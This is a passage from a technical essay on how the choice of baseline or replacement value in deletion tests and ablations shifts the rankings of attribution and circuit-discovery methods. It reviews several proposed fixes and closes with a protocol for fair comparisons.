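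The Quantus documentation covers this sensitivity. Its *User guidelines* list the replacement among the choices that usually influence results significantly, and suggest including a random explanation as a control. The front page gives pixel replacement as an example of a setting that influences how methods rank. The code can also print warnings, which users can turn off. This is enough information for a careful user to run the test several ways, but calling the function without reading further produces only one ranking, with black pixels as the replacement.

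Tools can also restrict the choice of baseline. The GitHub user JanAthmer asked how to set a zero baseline for occlusion in Inseq, a tool for explaining text generators, and was told that Inseq always used the unknown token as the baseline and didn't yet support others. The exchange is undated, and Inseq may have added the option since.

Tools for studying components more often require the user to choose the ablation. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library supports mean, zero and resample ablation, and Nadaf's worked example specifies its patching mode. But these options don't correspond to those in image software, so anyone who wanted one protocol for both would have to write part of it themselves.

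### How far can someone steer a ranking?

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how easily a researcher could choose a deletion test's settings to favour a particular method. They used only options common in published work: three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), three numbers of pixels per step, and attribution scores with or without normalisation. That gives 18 settings, but normalising usually leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, so perhaps only nine differ in practice.

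They compared LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP on four image datasets. On handwritten digits (MNIST), changing only the replacement changed which method scored best. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. For each method, Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched all the settings for the one that most favoured it over the other two. The next table shows which method came first under each of these settings. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and PneumoniaMNIST contains small chest X-rays.

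| Settings chosen to favour | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting settings) | Saliency | Saliency | LRP | Saliency |
| LRP | LRP | Saliency | LRP | Saliency |
| Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| KernelSHAP | Saliency | Saliency | KernelSHAP | Saliency |

On the chest X-rays, any of the three methods can win. On ImageNet, saliency always wins, though settings chosen for KernelSHAP shrink saliency's lead over it from 3.79 to 0.45. Three of the eight attempts to promote a method that wasn't already leading succeeded. The rankings are therefore vulnerable to the choice of settings, but less than the paper's claim that results "can change completely" might suggest. Some of the wins are also narrow. KernelSHAP beat saliency on the X-rays by 19.55 to 19.95, with 500 images and no confidence interval.

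However, the search may understate what a determined person could do. It optimised one method's score minus the sum of the other two, rather than looking for a setting where that method comes first. With so few settings, a person could run them all and pick any where that method wins.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also chose the best setting for each method separately, which reduced the areas far more. On ImageNet, LRP's area fell from 129.61 to 41.48. Part of this drop may come from a change of scale. Some areas for MNIST are larger than 28, the number of steps in the starting setting, so the areas appear to be sums over steps. Removing twice as many pixels per step would then roughly halve the area without improving the explanation. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that such scores aren't comparable between methods.

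Their proposed defence, the *Mean Resilience Rank*, works as follows:

1. List every setting that a researcher could reasonably use.
2. Rank all the methods under each setting.
3. Average each method's ranks, scaled so that 0 is best.

Averaged over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. Saliency therefore ranks last, although it ranked first on three of the four datasets under the starting settings. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than the spread of their ranks (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31), so the averages don't show which of the two is better.

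Averaging makes it harder to benefit from one convenient setting, but researchers still have some freedom in choosing the list of settings to average over. Two of the three replacements on this list are noise, so methods that do well under noise have an advantage in the average. Adding zeros or a realistic fill-in could change the result. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. They also note that the computation required grows quickly with the number of settings and methods, and that the ranks depend on which methods are included.

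The experiment shows that manipulation is possible but gives no evidence of how often it happens. A biased comparison can also arise without intent to mislead. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each of three replacements independently has an even chance of favouring either one. The probability that at least one replacement favours a given method is $1 - (1/2)^3$, or 87.5%. Real replacements don't give independent results, so the true figure would usually be lower. Still, a researcher who tries a second replacement only when the first gives a disappointing result will often find a favourable one, and may sincerely believe that the first was a mistake.

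Researchers who select a setting tend to favour their own method, so the bias should vary from paper to paper, whereas an unexamined shared default favours the same methods in every paper that uses it. If black pixels suit one attribution method, that method will look better in all ten papers that use them, which may be mistaken for replication. Repeating the test with another replacement could reveal this error, but checking the researchers' motives wouldn't.

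## Which replacement should a comparison use, and what should it report?

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging a method's rank over many settings, which limits how much the method can gain from one favorable replacement. Other researchers have tried to make the replacement harmless by training the model on masked inputs, filling the gaps more realistically, changing the score, or searching for a value that carries no information for the model.

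### Training the model on masked inputs

A classifier may react oddly to an image with a grey hole because it never met such images in training. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with this by training again:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in all of these images with a fixed value.
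3. Train a new copy of the network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares. The best attribution method is the one whose removals lower accuracy most.

ROAR trains the new networks on images with pixels removed, so unfamiliar images can't explain a fall in accuracy. But the attribution method explained the original network, not the new ones. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful explanation gives that pixel all the credit. When ROAR removes it and retrains, the new network uses the second pixel instead, and accuracy doesn't fall. The faithful explanation then scores no better than one that credits an irrelevant pixel.

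*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) raises two further objections to ROAR. ROAR retrains separate networks for each attribution method, so its scores reflect differences between networks as well as between methods. The holes left by removed pixels can also carry information. If a method marks a bird exactly, the hole has the shape of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise birds by their holes. Accuracy then stays high, which ROAR counts against the method even though it located the bird correctly.

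Their alternative is the *in-domain single-deletion score* (IDSDS). They fine-tune the network once, on ImageNet photographs in which half the images have one random patch set to zero. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or its class, so the hole can't reveal the class. They then divide each test image into patches, delete one at a time, and record how far the raw class score drops. For $N$ images,

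$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\text{attribution in each patch},\ \text{drop from deleting each patch}\big)$$

where $r$ is the rank correlation and 1 is a perfect score. One network serves every attribution method, and the test images have the same kind of hole as the fine-tuning images.

Fine-tuning hardly changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch deleted, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. Hesse and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the fine-tuned network is a fair stand-in for the original. The second result counts against this, because the test measures the network's response to missing patches, and fine-tuning changed that response. When Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on masked inputs, the ranking of Anchors and LIME reversed. An IDSDS ranking may therefore hold only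 for the fine-tuned network.

IDSDS also has its own baseline. Occlusion with the same patches and zeros would score a perfect 1 by construction, and other methods with a zero baseline may benefit to a lesser degree. Deleting a patch that counts against the class also raises the class score, which an absolute value can't show. This may partly explain why Hesse and colleagues found that signed attributions often beat their absolute values, contrary to earlier work.

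In a poster on the same work, Hesse and colleagues report that different baseline images and training seeds give consistent results. Training may be the reason, since it can teach a network to ignore whatever replaces a deleted patch. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, training removed nearly all the differences between replacements. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 takes about seven hours, and a researcher has to repeat it for each network and each baseline. The test also deletes only one patch at a time, so it misses the joint effect of two patches that can substitute for each other.

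Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-50s on ordinary images together with masked and blurred copies, using a loss function that reduces overconfidence. They ranked 12 attribution methods on each test image and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the rankings were across images. Averaged over five datasets and eight faithfulness scores, alpha rose by 0.067, but the effect was uneven. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score and fell from 0.53 to 0.42 for another. Accuracy on intact bird photographs fell from 76.6% to 73.9%.

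This experiment compared images, not replacements, so it doesn't show that training makes a ranking depend less on the baseline. The training masks may also favour some methods. Gomez and Mouchère made them by averaging the network's last feature maps, which is close to what Grad-CAM does, so the network was trained on the kind of holes that Grad-CAM produces.

### Filling the gap realistically

Another option is to keep the network unchanged and make the removed pixels harder to detect. ROAD ("remove and debias") estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. A diffusion model fills the removed areas with more realistic content.

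Blücher and colleagues give an argument for using diffusion. Networks generally can't run with part of the input missing, but a vision transformer can run without some patches because it can process a shorter list of them. When they compared leaving patches out with filling them in by diffusion, the transformer's confidence in the original class fell in much the same way, and its internal activations were similar. For that model, a realistic fill-in seems to approximate real absence well.

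Picard and colleagues illustrate their objection with a well-known example, a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful explanation ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The diffusion model then paints the snow back, because the rest of the image still shows a dog in a snowy landscape. The class score stays high, so the faithful explanation fails the test.

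An unfaithful explanation that highlights the dog does no worse. The test removes the dog, the diffusion model fills the space with more snow, and the score stays high again. The score also stays high for both explanations when the test removes the least important parts first, so neither order can distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. A better diffusion model would make the problem worse, because it would restore the snow more reliably. The objection also applies to ROAD when the cue is a broad area of colour, because the neighbours of a white pixel are mostly white.

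Inpainting measures how much a prediction depends on details that the rest of the picture doesn't reveal. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from what the model uses when the model relies on the background. Finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use attribution methods.

### Subtracting one removal order from the other

Blücher and colleagues leave the replacement as it is and change the score. Write $A_{\text{least}}$ for the area under the curve when the least important segments go first, $A_{\text{most}}$ for the area when the most important go first, and $R$ for the area that a random order gets (the R-OMS score). Their *symmetric relevance gain* is

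$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}} = (A_{\text{least}} - R) + (R - A_{\text{most}})$$

A random order has an area of $R$ in both directions, so its SRG is 0 whatever the replacement. Suppose a gentle replacement gives $R = 0.8$, and a method has areas of 0.9 and 0.5. Its SRG is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. With a crude replacement, $R$ might be 0.2 and the same method's areas 0.5 and 0.1, for an SRG of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Adding the two gains compensates for the unequal room for improvement in the two directions.

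Across the 40 set-ups, SRG produced 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate removal orders. The remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups was also much lower with SRG, at 0.0005 compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128.

SRG removes the effect of the random level, but a replacement can still suit one method better than another, as the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with the input (1, 5) shows. With two features, removing the least important first reverses the removal order, so the areas from the earlier example are enough to calculate SRG.

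| Replacement | SRG of gradient | SRG of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 7 − 9 = −2 | 9 − 7 = +2 |
| Mean, (0, 4) | 13 − 11 = +2 | 11 − 13 = −2 |

A higher SRG is better, so the winner still changes with the replacement.

Picard and colleagues found the same on a ResNet50, where the SRG ranking of 12 attribution methods still depended on which of 10 baselines they used. They attribute the difference to their harsher baselines. They again give no measure of agreement, so it is hard to judge how much the rankings conflict. The argument about room for improvement also relies on probabilities between 0 and 1, but they used raw class scores, which have no upper limit.

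Kakati and Puhan's comparison, which used the same subtraction, provides similar evidence. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP nearly vanished when blur replaced the mean colour. SRG is still a better default than either removal order alone, because it corrects a known distortion with one extra run per method.

### A baseline that switches the features off

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information while keeping images close to the training data. The usual baselines do better on one of these conditions by doing worse on the other.

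To escape this trade-off, they build an image that gives zero features in the network's second-to-last layer. They keep the magnitudes $r$ of the image's waves at their average over the dataset, so that the result looks fairly natural, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert g\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ gives the features in that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. Picard and colleagues report that this baseline removes information more efficiently than the usual baselines and stays closer to the training data.

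Part of that success follows from the set-up. They measure the two conditions by the fall in the class scores and the distance to the nearest training image, which both depend on the features that the optimisation pushed to zero. If all features are zero, that distance is the smallest norm of any training image's feature vector. Images that are half photograph and half baseline are a harder test, because nothing in the objective keeps their features small.

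Zero features don't quite make the network neutral between classes either, because the last layer adds a constant to each class score and these constants can differ. The optimised images also looked very different for different networks, so a comparison across networks would use a different replacement for each. Most importantly for rankings, Picard and colleagues don't show that the baseline puts attribution methods in the right order. They judge it by the trade-off between their two conditions.

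### Optimal ablation as a test for circuits

Li and Janson make a similar attempt for components with optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They compare it with three other ablations on the name task and on a "greater than" task. In the second task, GPT-2 small reads "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" and should continue with a number above 12.

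For each ablation, they searched for the circuits with the lowest loss when that ablation replaced everything outside the circuit. Among the best 1,000-connection circuits for the name task, the one for optimal ablation had the lowest loss. Based on their percentages, the loss was about 1.5 times as high for counterfactual ablation, 2.6 times as high for mean ablation and 8.3 times as high for resample ablation.

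Li and Janson also scored the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. For the name task, under the three older ablations, an optimised circuit with fewer connections had 84% to 85% less loss than the handmade circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. They count the smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation, because the earlier researchers had studied the mechanism closely and probably found the parts that matter.

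Another possibility is that trained constants partly make up for a gap in a mediocre circuit, which would also narrow the difference between a good circuit and a worse one. The constants can't carry information about a particular input, but they can supply whatever all the inputs need. A useful control is to train constants for random circuits of the same size. If these circuits do well too, a low loss is weak evidence that the original circuit is good.

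The ranking of search methods changed less across ablations than the losses did. Li and Janson introduced uniform gradient sampling, which learns a probability for each connection by partly ablating random sets of connections. It found circuits with lower loss than the other methods did at any given size, on both tasks and under all four ablations.

For three of the ablations, every method searched for circuits using the same ablation as the test, so the comparison is fair. For optimal ablation, the best constants depend on the circuit, and ACDC and attribution patching would take too long if they had to find new constants for every candidate, so these two used circuits found with counterfactual ablation. Uniform gradient sampling trained its constants together with the circuit. Part of uniform gradient sampling's lead under optimal ablation therefore comes from searching with the same ablation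 as the test.

One might want more from an ablation than low damage. In the "greater than" task, the counterfactual prompt changes the year so that it ends in 01. A number should come next in both prompts, so patching between them misses any component that signals this. Using a mean over "greater than" prompts or the best constant would miss it too, but a mean over ordinary text would remove the signal. Mean ablation can therefore reveal steps that paired patching misses, provided the average includes text from outside the task.

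### Controls of the same size

Any replacement disturbs the network, and some places in a network are more fragile than others. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, use a control to separate this fragility from the effect of removing what a block computed. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks, which process patches in sequence, with attention blocks. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ adds the change $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the network's running total. The control shuffles the values of $\Delta$ among the channels (the separate numbers that make up the output) and adds them at the same place, so the disturbance is exactly as large but no longer lines up with what the block computed.

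The table shows the accuracy loss, in percentage points, for five of the twelve blocks in the smallest model. Each control figure is an average over ten shuffles.

| Block | Mean ablation | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| L2B5 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| L2B6 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| L2B1 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

At L2B4, the block a standard analysis would rank as most important, shuffled numbers do as much damage as the real ablation. L3B3 is the only block where the real ablation does significantly more damage than the control. Over all twelve blocks, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83.

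Resample ablation ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. Two replacements can agree because both disturb the same fragile places, so without the control this agreement could be mistaken for good evidence that the ranking reflects what the blocks compute. Similarly, zeros and noise can agree on a ranking of image methods because both give scattered pixels higher scores.

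The result doesn't hold for every model. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real ablation and the control differed by up to 8.75 points in a single layer. The results for MambaVision also changed when Kousar and Zia ablated several blocks together. Replacing all six attention blocks caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for a shuffled control that kept the blocks' disturbances aligned. The attention blocks therefore carry important content that ablating one block at a time doesn't reveal.

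The control is also a replacement and has its own faults. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation, perhaps because shuffling moves large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore ran another control that flips the signs of random channels without changing their magnitudes, and it gave similar results for MambaVision. They suggest that circuit-finding methods such as ACDC could compare each effect with a control before removing a connection. They leave this to future work, so we don't yet know whether it would change which method performs best.

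### Is there one neutral value?

These proposals define "neutral" differently. Diffusion inpainting aims for a replacement that looks realistic, while IDSDS uses one that is familiar to the model from training. Picard and colleagues want a replacement whose features are zero, and Li and Janson want the one that does the least damage. These criteria can conflict. For example, Picard and colleagues argue that a baseline must not depend on the image, but a realistic fill-in has to depend on it.

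Most of the proposals aim to avoid giving the model strange inputs, but the linear model shows that this can't be enough. A linear model applies the same formula to every input, so strange inputs don't make its outputs unreliable. Even so, whether the gradient or gradient times input ranks first depends on the replacement.

Optimal ablation doesn't settle which method wins in the linear model either, because the best constant depends on the loss. It is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Suppose $x_2$ counts purchases, and 60% of customers bought nothing while the others bought ten each. The mean is 4 and the median is 0. If $x_1$ has a mean and median of 0, the gradient wins when the constants are means, and gradient times input wins when they are medians.

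The alternative view is that the replacement determines which question a comparison answers, so no value is right for all purposes. Li and Janson in effect accept this, because they derive optimal ablation from the particular question of how well the model could have done without a given component.

| Question | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Why did the model answer differently on these two inputs? | Counterfactual |
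| What sets this input apart from a typical one? | Mean |
| How well could the model do without this component's information about the input? | Optimal |
| Does this region contain anything that its surroundings don't reveal? | Realistic fill-in |
| Which steps does the task share with no other text? | Mean over ordinary text |

This view is more convincing, but it doesn't justify every replacement. Few researchers want to know what a network does when every word is replaced with an exclamation mark, or when registers take a value they never have in normal use. The work on neutral values helps rule out such cases. If a replacement makes the network confident of an unrelated class, or if a shuffled control does the same damage, the score doesn't measure what the researcher meant to measure.

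A claim that one method is simply better than another covers many questions. It therefore needs evidence from more than one replacement.

### A protocol for comparisons

Blücher and colleagues ran a small version of the experiment needed for such a claim. They computed Shapley values with four baselines and tested each version with the same four replacements. The table shows how much SRG each version lost compared with the version whose baseline matched the test.

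| Method's baseline | Test: mean colour | Test: training photograph | Test: colour from same photograph | Test: classical inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training photograph | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Colour from same photograph | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Classical inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The matching baseline comes first in three columns and a close second in the other. The four baselines rank very differently in the mean-colour and inpainting columns (Kendall's tau = −0.67). The top two in the mean-colour column are only 0.001 apart, so their order means little, but the matching baseline's lead of 0.048 in the inpainting column is more meaningful.

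The grid also shows how much of one method's lead over another comes from matching the baseline to the test, which a single row of results can't show. In the inpainting test, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching baseline and 0.40 with the mean colour, while LRP scored 0.35. Matching therefore accounts for 0.07 of the 0.12 lead, and Shapley values still lead by 0.05 without it.

A full comparison could follow these steps:

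1. **Fix the main test in advance.** State the question and choose the replacement that fits it. Also fix the score, the number of pixels or connections per step, and the gap below which two methods count as tied. Kakati and Puhan specified their main test beforehand, and Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 points after a pilot but before their main runs.
2. **Add at least two replacements with different weaknesses.** For images, these could be a flat colour and a realistic fill-in. For circuits, they could be a mean over the task and optimal ablation, if the main test uses counterfactuals.
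3. **Cross the baselines.** Run each method with every baseline it can take, and score every version with every replacement. Five methods with three baselines and three tests need 15 sets of attributions and 45 scores. A method without a baseline gets one row.
4. **Include controls.** Add a random order and an explanation that ignores the model, such as an edge detector. For circuits, add random circuits of the same size. For single components, add shuffled controls, and use several shuffles. In one block of another network, Kousar and Zia found a difference of 1.65 points between control and ablation with one shuffle, but 0.32 with ten.
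5. **Name both baselines in every entry.** Give the scale of the pixels and the data behind any mean. When Kousar and Zia enlarged their images but kept the old means, an overall difference of 0.23 points between ablation and control disappeared.
6. **Report agreement and gaps together.** Give Kendall's tau for each pair of tests, and the differences between methods with confidence intervals from the same inputs. Tau alone treats a swap between two tied methods like a swap between the best and the next best.

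If one method beats another in every test when both use the same baseline, and both beat the controls, the researcher can claim that the first method's rule is better on that model and data. If the ranking changes between tests, the claim should name the replacement. "Finds the pixels that lower the class score fastest when blackened" is a narrower claim than "more faithful", but other researchers can check it.
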